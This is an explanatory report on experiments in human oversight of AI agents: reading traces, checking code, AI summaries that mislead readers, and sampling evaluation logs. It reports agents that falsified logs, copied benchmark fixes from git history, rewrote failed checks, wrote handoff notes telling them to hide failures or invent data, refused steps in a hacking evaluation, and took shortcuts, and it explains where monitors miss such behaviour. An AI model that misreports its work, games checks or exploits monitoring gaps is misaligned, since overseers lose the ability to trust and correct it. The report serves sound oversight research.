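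In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once and could watch the browser, read the trace and take over at any time. Adding a pizza to a restaurant's online cart went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, and collecting every tuna appetizer from a recipe site went wrong in five of ten. Working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium went wrong in ten of twelve. In six of those ten, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

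In the single failure with the pizza, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. Reading the whole log would not have revealed the error, because the agent had written the false entry. The evidence against it was in the browser, which recorded what the restaurant's website had done.

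Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter displays of finished tasks. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short written justification with links to screenshots. The third, a specification, listed the requirements an answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum visitor would bring no guests. The full trace remained available beside each display.

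People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the written justification and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People also took longest with the specification, at nearly nine minutes a task compared with six and a half for the other two. When they accepted a wrong answer, the most common reason was that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The flowchart gave people an outline of the steps, which can be sensible even when one of the steps went wrong. Participants who ranked the displays for checking an answer put the full trace first, but it came last when all 12 participants ranked the displays by preference.

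For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant passage and screenshot. Twelve new people judged eight finished tasks, half with this display and half with the ordinary trace. Half the agent's answers were wrong.

Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the ordinary trace, a difference of two judgments out of 48 that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider meaningful. Based on the published averages, this difference came entirely from participants rejecting fewer right answers. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new display did not help them catch more errors.

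When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the display than with the ordinary trace, averaging 4.8 rather than 3.6 on a seven-point scale. With so few people, the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside each completed requirement raised people's confidence. They had prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a check mark.

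Many participants also used the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have made the results for the two displays more similar. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life. If so, people would do worse with both displays outside the laboratory.

### Where checks of an agent's code fail

Errors in code often take special training to recognise, unlike a wrong price on a website. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it failed an automatic check, with a comment that pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect but passed the check. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code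 met every requirement.

One of the tasks was to calculate what each member of a club owed from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds, as it did cancellations, instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily reveal this mistake. Testing a cancelled charge would be sensible but would not reveal it either. Testing a member with a $40 charge and a $40 refund would, because the total should be zero and the faulty code returns $40. Someone could also find the mistake by reading the code.

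The researchers tracked how far people got in all 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results. After the first three tasks, everyone learned how their solutions had done, so the table separates the two rounds.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) | Total (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required automatic check | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 | 40 |
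| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it after all these stages | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Fixed it by any route | 10 | 18 | 28 |

Very few people failed to check. By far the most common problem, which occurred in 25 tasks, was that people checked but didn't check anything that mattered. Two of those tasks still ended well by other routes. In most of the rest, people reran an existing example or asked the agent to look over its code without saying what to look for. More data would not have helped them, since they already had the complete code, the full requirements and a panel where they could run the code on any input, but they had no idea what might be wrong. The life-support operators didn't have this problem, because their training had taught them which readings would test each diagnosis.

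In five tasks, programmers produced a result that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. Their behaviour resembles that of the operators who looked at the nitrogen flow without taking it in, although some of the programmers may have misunderstood what they saw. In four more tasks, they recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

People handed over faulty code in 43 of the 71 tasks. In 34 of those 43 (79%), they rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at four or five out of five. Their confidence was almost as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. A manager would therefore learn very little by asking an engineer whether they are sure of their code.

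Asking about effort works slightly better, if the manager knows how the engineer usually answers. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost one point higher, out of five, on the task where they fixed the defect. Comparing ratings between people was much less informative.

The defects also varied widely in difficulty. People fixed the refund error in nine of 12 attempts. In another task, code that merged overlapping classes in the same room also wrongly merged back-to-back ones, such as a class ending at ten and another starting at ten. Only one of 12 people fixed that error. The overall success rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose. Average confidence was 4.5 for the refund task and 4.1 for the class task.

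### Experience of failure

Of the remedies in these studies, seeing the machine fail has the clearest benefit. In the second life-support experiment, half of the operators received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of those 44 people followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. The early failure also made people check more thoroughly for the rest of the session, even as their trust in the aid slowly recovered. In one of the groups, the extra checking lasted through 20 correct diagnoses.

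Learning to catch one kind of failure may not help operators catch other kinds. During training, Bahner and colleagues exposed some operators to faults for which the aid raised no alarm. Those operators later made fewer omission errors, meaning they were less likely to overlook a problem because the aid was silent. But they were just as likely as other trainees to follow a wrong diagnosis.

In the programming study, the effect of a visible failure seems to have faded almost immediately. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, people fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Across all task orders, people who had already encountered a visible failure did no better than those who had not.

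These results are easier to reconcile if failures teach people what to check rather than making them generally wary. An operator who has seen one wrong diagnosis knows that the next could also be wrong and already knows which readings would reveal it, but a programmer who has seen the agent return an empty list has learned nothing about refunds. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, planting known errors in an AI system's output, as Kupfer and colleagues suggest, would work best where the real errors are of a familiar kind.

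Feedback on people's own results looks more promising. Success with silent defects rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen which of their solutions failed. They did not check more often, but they were much more likely to recognise a defect. Practice could explain some of the improvement, because no comparison group did two rounds without feedback. In the second round, participants still missed about half of the defects, and their confidence predicted their success no better than before.

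### Warnings, colleagues and time

Warnings by themselves do much less. Every operator in the life-support experiments had received one. In the second experiment, reported in Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation*, students practised diagnosing faults without any aid for about four hours and had to pass a 45-minute practical test the next day. The researchers then introduced the aid and told them always to cross-check it. A fifth of those who had never seen it fail still followed its first wrong diagnosis. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the earlier literature, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it. This seems right about instructions but too strong about training that includes real failures of the relevant kind.

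Adding a second overseer may not help either. In *Monitoring and cross-checking automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people monitor an automated process in a simulated chemical plant alongside other work. Some worked alone, and others believed that a crewmate was monitoring the same process. Those with a crewmate checked it significantly less, and the combined checks of both people were not significantly more than those of one person working alone. A company that requires two engineers to approve each deletion may get only as much checking as one engineer would do alone. Telling each engineer to examine a different part of the record might avoid this, but the experiment didn't test it.

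The effect of extra time is less clear. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the programming tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped when people missed it. People also spent a larger share of their time not typing in successful attempts (62%, against 43% in unsuccessful ones), which may be more telling. Those pauses are consistent with reading and thinking, but a keyboard log can't show what people were doing.

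More time would probably help most with errors caused by inattention. The life-support operators who caught the wrong diagnosis did so by looking longer at readings they already understood. More time seems less useful to someone who keeps rerunning the same example because they can't think of a better test.

### Knowing what to check

In the programming study, more skilled participants fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Participants rated their own skill, and the groups had only 6, 23 and 7 members. Each person had two such tasks, so beginners fixed two defects out of 12 and advanced programmers eight out of 14. If the advanced programmers had failed at two more tasks, their rate would have been 43%, barely above that of the intermediates. The trend fits common sense and is statistically significant, but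 the exact rates could easily differ in another sample.

People who regularly delegated work to AI agents were not detectably more thorough than those who seldom did, and they did not find detectably more defects. This matters for hiring, because a company might easily treat experience with coding agents as the main qualification for overseeing them. Less experienced programmers were no less confident than the others, so they may not know when to ask a colleague for help.

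Even the advanced group missed six out of 14 defects in functions short enough to read in a few minutes. In all of these experiments, a competent person could in principle have understood the evidence. The readings always plainly contradicted the wrong diagnosis, the applicants' files listed their degrees, and one well-chosen input exposed each faulty program. The researchers needed tasks like these because they could not have counted the errors without knowing the right answers. People therefore failed even though conditions were fairly favourable for checking. Conditions in the last trace study were even more favourable, since half of the agent's answers were wrong.

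In other respects, the laboratory experiments may have understated how well people check automated answers. One programmer said they would have done more checking on a serious task. An engineer who has run the same payroll database for years would also know many of its weak points.

That advantage disappears when an agent's work goes beyond what its overseer knows. Some of the programmers reached that point even on these short tasks. One understood what the code was supposed to produce but not all of how it worked, and accepted it after running the available tests. Others had the agent write the tests as well. Dissanayake and colleagues point out that this can be reasonable, as long as the person knows what the tests cover and can interpret the results.

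## Experiments on decisions made from AI summaries

An AI summary can replace the record with a shorter account without recommending a decision, and readers may feel that the judgment is entirely their own. To find out how much the summary shaped that judgment, researchers have to compare people who read it with people who read the original, but few have done so. More often, they measure how summaries differ from their sources, which shows where readers could go wrong but not how many readers do.

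### Reviews that change their tone

For *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 broadcast interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. Averaged across the models, the summary's label differed from the source's in 26.42% of cases. In 10.12% of cases, the summary matched the opening of the text clearly better than the middle. A summary of the payroll log with the same bias could miss the trouble, which starts past the middle.

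Some of the changes counted in the 26% figure are likely to be labelling errors. GPT-4o-mini agreed with reviewers' own star ratings in 92% of a test set of 500 reviews. Each comparison needs two labels, so an 8% error rate, with independent errors, would produce an apparent change in about 15% of cases even if every summary were faithful. Errors on a review and on its summary probably tend to coincide, which would lower the 15%.

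A changed label isn't always a distortion. An earlier version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025) includes a tablet review that opens with praise and ends with the writer returning the tablet because it has too little storage. The AI summary mentions the good points and also ends with the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, but a shopper might well find the summary more useful. A peer reviewer objected that choosing what to emphasise is part of summarising, and that the study had no human summarisers for comparison. In their reply, Alessa and colleagues agreed that they couldn't tell whether people would do better or worse.

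The direction of the changes matters more to an overseer than their number. In the earlier version, the most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral. Only about 4% of the review summaries made a neutral or negative review sound positive, and that share was almost the same for all four models tested.

### Would you buy it?

Alessa and colleagues had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or AI summaries of those reviews. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, people said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time after reading a summary and 52.3% after reading an original review. The published abstract calls this "32% more likely", but the gap is in percentage points. In relative terms, people said yes 60% more often after reading a summary. They were also willing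 to pay 4.5% more.

The products were the same in both conditions, but the researchers used only summaries in which the model had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review positive. These summaries were also shorter and presumably tidier than the reviews. Since nobody read a faithful summary of the same reviews, the experiment can't separate the effect of the false tone from the effect of a shorter, tidier text. Participants also didn't spend any money.

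The sample is small, but the result probably isn't due to chance. If the two conditions were the same size, the test statistic that Alessa and colleagues report corresponds to roughly 700 answers, or about ten per person. Their test treats those answers as independent, which overstates the certainty because one person's answers tend to be similar. But even if each person had given only one answer, the gap would be nearly three times its standard error.

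As a rough estimate for ordinary use, if 4% of summaries turn a review positive and each of those raises the share of buyers by 31 points, the average effect over all summaries would be a little over one point, before any offset from summaries that tone down praise. An online shop could reasonably ignore an effect that small, but an overseer can't, because oversight is meant to catch bad cases that read like good ones.

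The models are another reason to be cautious about the rates. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* lists six, including GPT-3.5-turbo and several small open models, all far behind what companies use in late 2026. Better models may change the tone less often, but there is no obvious reason why the changes they do make would affect readers less.

### People who saw it for themselves

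Reading the record before the summary seems a natural defence, since a summary shouldn't be able to mislead someone who already knows what happened. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested people in nearly that position. The study used two 25-second animated clips in which a red car approaches a junction and hits a pedestrian. The clips are almost identical, except that one has a stop sign at the junction and the other a yield sign.

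SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that the researchers first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for factual, neutral summaries of at least 300 words, five from each model for each clip. All 20 summaries contained mistakes. Nineteen omitted the collision, and twelve added things that were not in the clip, such as extra vehicles.

The models left out the collision even though 300 words is plenty to describe 25 seconds of video. They may never have detected it. AI systems often process video as a series of still frames, and a brief impact can fall between them. If that happened, the models failed at perception more than at summarising, and an AI reading a text log wouldn't have the same problem. Two clips and one prompt are also a narrow basis for estimating a general error rate.

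In the memory experiment, 331 people watched one of the clips. A day or two later, they read a summary of it and took a 12-question test that included a question about whether the sign had been a stop sign or a yield sign. Among people whose summary had the right sign, 83.6% answered that question correctly, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary had the wrong one. The researchers had edited the wrong sign into AI-written text, so this experiment measures the effect of a deliberate error rather than the models' own mistakes. It also didn't test whether leaving the collision out of a summary makes people forget the collision.

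The design closely resembles the earlier test of control, which measures whether decisions follow the facts or their presentation. If the results were similar for both signs, the share of people who answered "stop sign" was as follows.

| What people had watched | Summary with a stop sign | Summary with a yield sign |
|---|---|---|
| Clip with a stop sign | 83.6% | 44.8% |
| Clip with a yield sign | 55.2% | 16.4% |

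Changing only the summary people had just read moved their answers by 39 points, while changing the event they had watched moved them by 28.

Everyone in the experiment read a summary, so the 39-point difference combines the help from a correct reminder with the harm from a wrong one. A road sign is also a minor detail, and people might remember a collision better. Participants remembered at least part of the clip, since 96.6% correctly recalled whether it was day or night. The experiment doesn't show whether the summary changed their memory of the sign or whether people with a faint memory deferred to the text, but an overseer would make the same wrong decision in either case.

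Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that people accepted a summary's error equally often whether the researchers attributed the summary to an AI or to a human. Trust in AI and familiarity with it also made no difference. A label such as "AI-generated, may contain errors" is therefore unlikely to protect an overseer much.

Timing may matter more. SmarterArticles recounts 1978 experiments by Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues, in which misleading information distorted memory more when it came just before the memory test than just after the event. A request for approval comes just before the decision, when, by this finding, a misleading summary would do the most damage. An engineer might skim the payroll log in the afternoon and notice a failed check, then approve the deletion the next morning after reading that every check had passed. Having seen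 the log the day before might not prevent this mistake, but notes taken while reading it, or the log itself on the screen at the moment of approval, would guard against it.

Some overseers would question the AI instead of just reading its summary. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology experiment described in *Slip Through the Chat*, 180 people read three articles, on a British shoplifting case, the funding of drug development, and Thai politics after the 2023 election. One group read only the articles. Others also read an AI summary or discussed the articles with a chatbot, and some of the summaries and chats contained planted falsehoods. Misleading chats did more harm than misleading summaries. People who talked with a misleading chatbot were 2.92 times as likely to form false memories as people who read only the articles. Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe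 it* adds that people given misleading summaries or chats also retained less of the true information and felt less sure of what they remembered.

The experiment had five groups, with only about 36 people in each if the researchers divided them evenly. They made the AI mislead people on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary assistant would. It does suggest that questioning an agent about its own log is a poor substitute for opening the log, even though questioning feels more thorough than reading a report.

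### Warnings that drop out

When a report on a successful job mentions one urgent problem, most of the text is about the success, and a summary can easily leave the problem out. A small pilot experiment in 2026 tested whether summaries keep such problems, using six invented status reports that each contained good news and one urgent fact. In one report, the urgent fact was that the nightly backups still pointed at a database the company had just replaced. A model summarised each report, and a model acting as monitor then looked for anything urgent in the summary.

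When the models were asked only for a summary, the monitor detected the danger from GPT-4o-mini's summaries 38% of the time and from GPT-4o's 62% of the time. When they were asked to note anything that needed attention, the monitor detected the danger every time. These summaries were no longer than the plain ones, so the plain ones could have included the warning in place of other details.

The pilot also re-summarised the summaries four times, down to 20 words. By the end, GPT-4o-mini's rate was 25%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, had a rate of 67%. All but one of Claude's failures involved the backup report. These failures were different because Claude kept the problem but called it "low urgency", for a reason that the original report contradicted. A reader who searched the text for "backups" would have found the word and felt reassured.

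The test used six reports, a few runs of each and one person to score the answers, so a larger test could easily produce different percentages. The decline is expected, though, because losses compound. If each of four steps keeps a fact 90% of the time, the fact reaches the end about two-thirds of the time. Companies build such chains without planning to, when an agent's report feeds a team's daily digest and the digest feeds a manager's dashboard.

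### Permissions that nobody gave

Summaries can also add information that isn't in the record. A long-running agent eventually produces more text than its model can handle at once, so it writes itself a handoff summary, discards most of the history and continues from the summary alone. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested how often these summaries contain rules that the record doesn't support. The agents worked on invented office and coding tasks, and a ledger listed which actions each task allowed, forbade or allowed only with approval. Two AI readers then compared suspicious summaries with the ledger.

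On tasks held back for testing, 1.2% of one small open model's summaries contained a restriction with no basis, and 0.1% contained a false permission. For another small open model, the rates were 2.4% and 1.3%. The true rates are probably higher, because the readers saw only summaries that a simple program had flagged.

Nearly all the false permissions in the later tests came from a real approval or remark. Of the 42, 18 followed an approval that someone had since withdrawn, and 21 followed a casual remark by a person with no authority to approve anything, such as "cron tweaks don't need approval". In one case, a colleague approved renaming a file or record and withdrew the approval two steps later, but the handoff summary mentioned only the approval.

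To test whether such sentences affect what agents do, Chu reran the next stage from the moment of the handoff, with the false sentence replaced by harmless filler. Without the false permissions, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Chu chose that comparison after seeing the data, and in a later set the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. Removing the false restrictions, which was the test Chu had planned in advance, had no significant effect. Agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summaries and in 119 of 148 without the false sentences.

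Chu also found that when the summary contained a planted false approval, adding the true list of permissions underneath only partly corrected the agent's behaviour. The reader was an AI, and a person given both the record and the summary might do better, but the stop-sign experiment gives little reason to assume so.

People rarely read these handoff notes. If the payroll agent's notes had wrongly recorded an approval for the deletion, its final report would repeat the approval, and an engineer who compared the report with the notes would find that they agreed. Only the log from before the handoff would show the mistake.

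### What summaries do well

Someone with only ten minutes may still be better off with a summary than with the full log. A summariser that passes on a warning 38% of the time still gives people more warnings than a log they don't open. In the stop-sign experiment, people with an accurate summary did well when tested on an event they had seen a day or two before.

The best-known evidence that AI summaries make long documents more usable comes from finance. In *Bloated Disclosures*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) used ChatGPT to summarise parts of company annual reports and transcripts of calls with investors. The summaries were far shorter than the originals, and their tone explained the stock market's reaction better. Summaries of positive documents were also more positive than the originals, and summaries of negative documents were more negative.

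By Alessa and colleagues' measure, a summary that turned a mildly positive document from neutral to positive would count as an error. But the change may help an investor by removing padding that hides what the company's managers are reporting. It helps only if the sharper tone is right, and the stock market is a reasonable check on that for the typical report but a poor one for rare problems. If a summary omitted a danger that investors had also overlooked, the price wouldn't have moved and the summary would have scored well.

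AI summaries can also discourage people from reading the source material. *First Impressions* (2026) cites earlier research finding that people who see AI summaries of search results are less likely to click on the links below them. It also cites a study in which AI summaries of social media discussions led people to see polarised threads as balanced. A summary may therefore keep some overseers from opening a log they would otherwise have read, though others would never have opened it anyway.

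### Accident and steering

The errors described so far were either accidental or planted by the researchers. A summariser that steered its readers would choose which cases to distort, so the purchase experiment is more informative about steering than about accidents. Its false positives were hand-picked, which exaggerates the harm from errors in everyday use, but a summariser with something to gain would pick similar cases.

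Such a summariser would only have to leave out a fact to get a deletion approved. The payroll engineer has no prior opinion about whether 312 records arrived intact, and may have read nothing about them except the agent's report. With the fact missing, the engineer's existing values would lead them to approve the deletion.

Something like steering has already appeared in AI training, though it was aimed at other AI systems. Chu cites OpenAI reports of handoff summaries that contained instructions to hide failures or to invent missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI could find these instructions because it had the summaries and checked them. It flagged them in 2.15% of one model's handoff summaries during training and 0.27% of another's, and it says that better grading lowered the rate in later runs.

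### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Specific instructions have the strongest support. In Chu's experiments, the agents' standing instructions included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Replacing it with an explanation of where such requirements come from reduced the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions from 5.0% to 1.8% on the first set of tasks, and from 1.8% to 0.3% on new ones. Agents still asked for the approvals they needed. The pilot on urgent facts also suggests that specific instructions help.

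General instructions to be unbiased do little. When Alessa and colleagues told one model to be an unbiased summariser and preserve the tone of the text, its rate of framing changes went from 14.5% to 15.2% on reviews and from 21.9% to 21.0% on interviews. None of the 18 remedies they tried worked in every case, and several made something else worse. The method that best preserved the tone of reviews for this model made negative words less likely, which lowered the rate to 13.6%. That would be a bad choice for reports to an overseer, because warnings are full of negative words. Instructions also help only if the summariser follows them, so none of this protects against a summariser that steers its reader.

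In a small trace experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, links from a summary to the underlying passages did not help people catch more errors. People tend not to click such links, so a much better result elsewhere seems unlikely.

A program can spare readers some of the checking by confirming that every quotation in a summary appears word for word in the record. None of these experiments tested that with readers, but the errors they collected show what it would catch. It would expose invented entries if the summariser had to support each claim with a quotation. It would miss the withdrawn approval, because the colleague had approved the change at first. It would also miss a warning that the summary left out, because there would be no quotation to check.

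Having people actively review an AI summary may help somewhat. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues gave 432 people an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, starting a day later, tested how an AI-generated police report affected their memory and view of the incident. Errors in the report distorted both. According to the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), active review was one of two safeguards that gave partial protection.

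The last remedy is to commission summaries from several AI systems and look for disagreement. This works only if the systems make different mistakes, and these studies suggest that they often make the same ones. One model omitted the collision from all ten of its accident summaries, and the other omitted it from nine of its ten. If each summary from the first model is paired with each from the second, both omit the collision in 90 of the 100 pairs. In the other ten, the disagreement would at least have alerted a reader. In Alessa and colleagues' earlier version, all four models tended to tone down praise in reviews, so a majority vote among them would tend to do the same.

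Using two copies of one model as readers is even worse. Chu's AI readers were both Claude Opus 5.5, and they agreed closely with each other. But Chu read 60 of the same items without seeing their verdicts and found an unsupported rule in 12 that the pair had not confirmed. The pair had confirmed only seven in total. A second person who read half of those 60 items mostly agreed with Chu.

Different instructions may produce more independent summaries than different models do. In the pilot, changing the model raised the recovery of urgent facts from 38% to 62%, and changing the instruction raised it to 100%. A company could therefore ask one system for an ordinary report and another for the best case against approving the work. The payroll engineer would then also have a text meant to raise problems such as the skipped records. These experiments do not show whether engineers would decide better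 with both texts.

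## How the records of working AI systems are read in practice

Evaluators, who test AI systems for developers, governments and researchers, are well placed to use raw data. They usually have the complete logs, time set aside to read them, and knowledge of how agents tend to fail. Even so, they read only a small share of the logs themselves.

### Which logs a person opens

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), a team that includes staff from the UK AI Security Institute and the independent evaluator METR, describe current practice in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. They consider it impractical to read every log in a large collection, so they suggest reading some in full and only the start and end of others. Evaluators can pick logs at random or by signs of trouble, such as an error or success in suspiciously few steps. When something odd turns up, reading about five turns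 on either side of it may be more useful than reading the whole log.

These shortcuts miss different things. Someone who read only the start and end of the payroll log would miss the damaged records in between, but someone who looked for runs with failed checks would find them, because the check failed before the agent rewrote it.

Evaluators also lose some information before they start reading the logs. Dubois and colleagues suggest removing incomplete runs when preparing them. That makes sense for measuring a model's performance, but it could discard a run that stopped because the agent had broken something.

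In one worked example, models did unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking challenges. The researchers read some low-scoring runs and found agents declining to take key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". To see how common this was, they searched the logs for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". The search found a few cases but missed refusals that were worded differently, so they concluded that they needed a more sophisticated method. Evaluators often use a second AI model to scan the logs. These scanners detect explicit signs of misbehaviour better than subtle ones, and Dubois and colleagues say that they work best when people check their results.

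People can also take a long time to recognize that information in a log is important. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful requests, researchers discovered only later that some error messages showed a folder called "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested.

### What AI found in the logs

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine sets of tasks, for 21,730 runs in all. The runs cost about $40,000 and produced 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At three-quarters of a word per token and Brysbaert's average reading speed, one person reading 2,000 hours a year would need about 66 years to finish. Much of the text is probably repetition, because agents usually resend their history each time they call the model, but reading even a tenth of it would take more than six years.

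The researchers used an AI tool called Docent to search the logs for four of the nine sets of tasks. It turned up behaviour that the scores had hidden:

- Some agents looked up the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task.
- Agents booking flights in a customer-service test used the wrong credit card, which would be disastrous with real customers.
- One agent's set-up had leaked test data to it. The researchers found this only after paying for the runs, and they excluded its results.
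- An instruction not to guess led some models to withhold answers even when they had found the right information.

A person can confirm findings like the first two by opening the log, which shows whether the agent visited the page with the answers. For such findings, the AI only has to point to the right place, and nobody has to trust its judgment.

People who check only the logs that an AI scanner flags can't tell what it missed. Suppose the scanner flags 100 of 10,000 runs, and people read all 100 logs and find real problems in 60. They now know that 40% of the flags were false alarms, but they don't know how many of the other 9,900 runs had problems. It could be none or a thousand. To estimate that number, they have to read some of the logs that the scanner didn't flag.

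### How many logs are enough

If a share p of runs is bad, the chance that n random runs include at least one bad run is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, a reader has to check about 3/p runs, where p is the share of runs that go wrong. If one run in 10,000 goes wrong, that means reading the logs of about 30,000 runs. At 84 minutes each, the time needed for the payroll log, this would take 42,000 hours, or 21 years of full-time work for one person. The company with 1,000 runs a day would have to read every log it produced in a month.

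The same formula limits what a company can conclude from a clean sample. If 1% of runs were bad, a reviewer who read 300 at random would have about a 5% chance of finding nothing wrong, so 300 clean runs show only that the rate is probably below 1%. After 420 hours of reading, the company still can't rule out nearly ten bad runs a day. In the scanner example, if 300 of the 9,900 unflagged runs were read and found clean, the unflagged runs could still contain up to 99 missed problems, more than the 60 the scanner found.

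These figures hold only if readers recognise every problem they see. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers recognised the silent defect in only 30 of 71 tasks. If log readers did no better, the 30,000 runs would become about 71,000.

Searching for signs of trouble is much more efficient when those signs are far more common in bad runs than in others. Suppose agents rewrite a check after failing it in 1% of runs, and these include half of all bad runs. If one in 200 of these flagged runs is bad, reading 600 of them gives a 95% chance of finding a problem. That still takes 840 hours, a fiftieth of the time needed without the sign. The search misses the other half of the bad runs because they lack the sign.

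Evaluators therefore need random reading as well, which may also deter misreporting under the conditions described earlier.

### Summaries that point to the raw action

A scanner also needs a description of what counts as a problem. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix known faults in software. Some agents used the command git log to look through the project's saved history, where they found and copied the fix people had already written. When the researchers showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6, the model called it "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after reading a report that described it.

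Hodoscope is a tool for finding problems that nobody has described yet. It splits each log into single actions, and a language model writes a short summary of what each action was for. The tool then places the summaries on a map, with similar ones close together, and compares groups of runs, such as those of different models. For a group g and a point p on the map, it calculates

Δ(p) = f_g(p) − average of f over the other groups at p

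where f is the density of a group's actions around that point. If 5% of one model's actions fall in a small area that holds 1% of the other models' actions, the area shows up in red. A person then clicks on a few of the red points and reads the original actions.

The summaries deliberately leave out details such as the project's name. Searches for a function in two different programs are then grouped together, even though their raw text would look quite different. This makes it easier to see when one model keeps doing something the others don't.

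Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would have to open, following Hodoscope's suggested order, before reaching a confirmed case of cheating. They did this for the history trick in two coding benchmarks and for ImpossibleBench, whose tasks can only be passed by cheating.

| Test | With Hodoscope | Without summaries | With weaker AI models | In random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
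| History trick, Commit0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 8 | 2 | 91 |
| History trick, SWE-bench | 3 | 31 | 4 | 29 |

In the third test, the tool did no better than random order when it worked from the raw text. When it worked from summaries, using weaker models to write and place them made its results only slightly worse. This second result is encouraging by the earlier test of control, because replacing the summarising layer hardly changed what the reviewer would find.

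A program that looked for known kinds of cheating produced these counts, so they measure how soon a reviewer would reach the evidence, not whether the reviewer would understand it. The researchers did understand it, but they were AI researchers, who know why it matters that an agent has read a project's history. They discovered the history trick in Commit0, where it was previously unknown, and spent less than ten minutes reviewing actions for each finding. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the old history, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

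Hodoscope also depends on differences between groups, so if every model cheats equally often, the densities cancel out and nothing turns red. Its summaries can also drop the detail that matters. "Edited a validation rule" could describe both the payroll agent's rewrite and a harmless correction, and a reader would have to open the action to tell them apart.

Hodoscope compares agents' actions rather than their stated reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The record therefore reveals less about why an agent acted, so comparing actions may be an advantage.

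### A right answer from one fly

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. Its results were within the allowed margin, so it would have passed an automatic check.

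The team went through the agent's steps and found that it had used a single fly to stand for the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average. For example, if three flies move at speeds of 4, 10 and 16, an agent that uses only the second fly gets the right average, 10, by luck. If the speeds are 8, 6 and 16, the average is still 10, but the same shortcut gives 6.

The team could find this error only by looking at the agent's steps, which is a strong argument for keeping a record of them. But to recognize it as an error, they also had to know the laboratory's rule of calculating each fly separately. Someone from outside the field could read the same steps and think picking a typical fly was a sensible way to save time.

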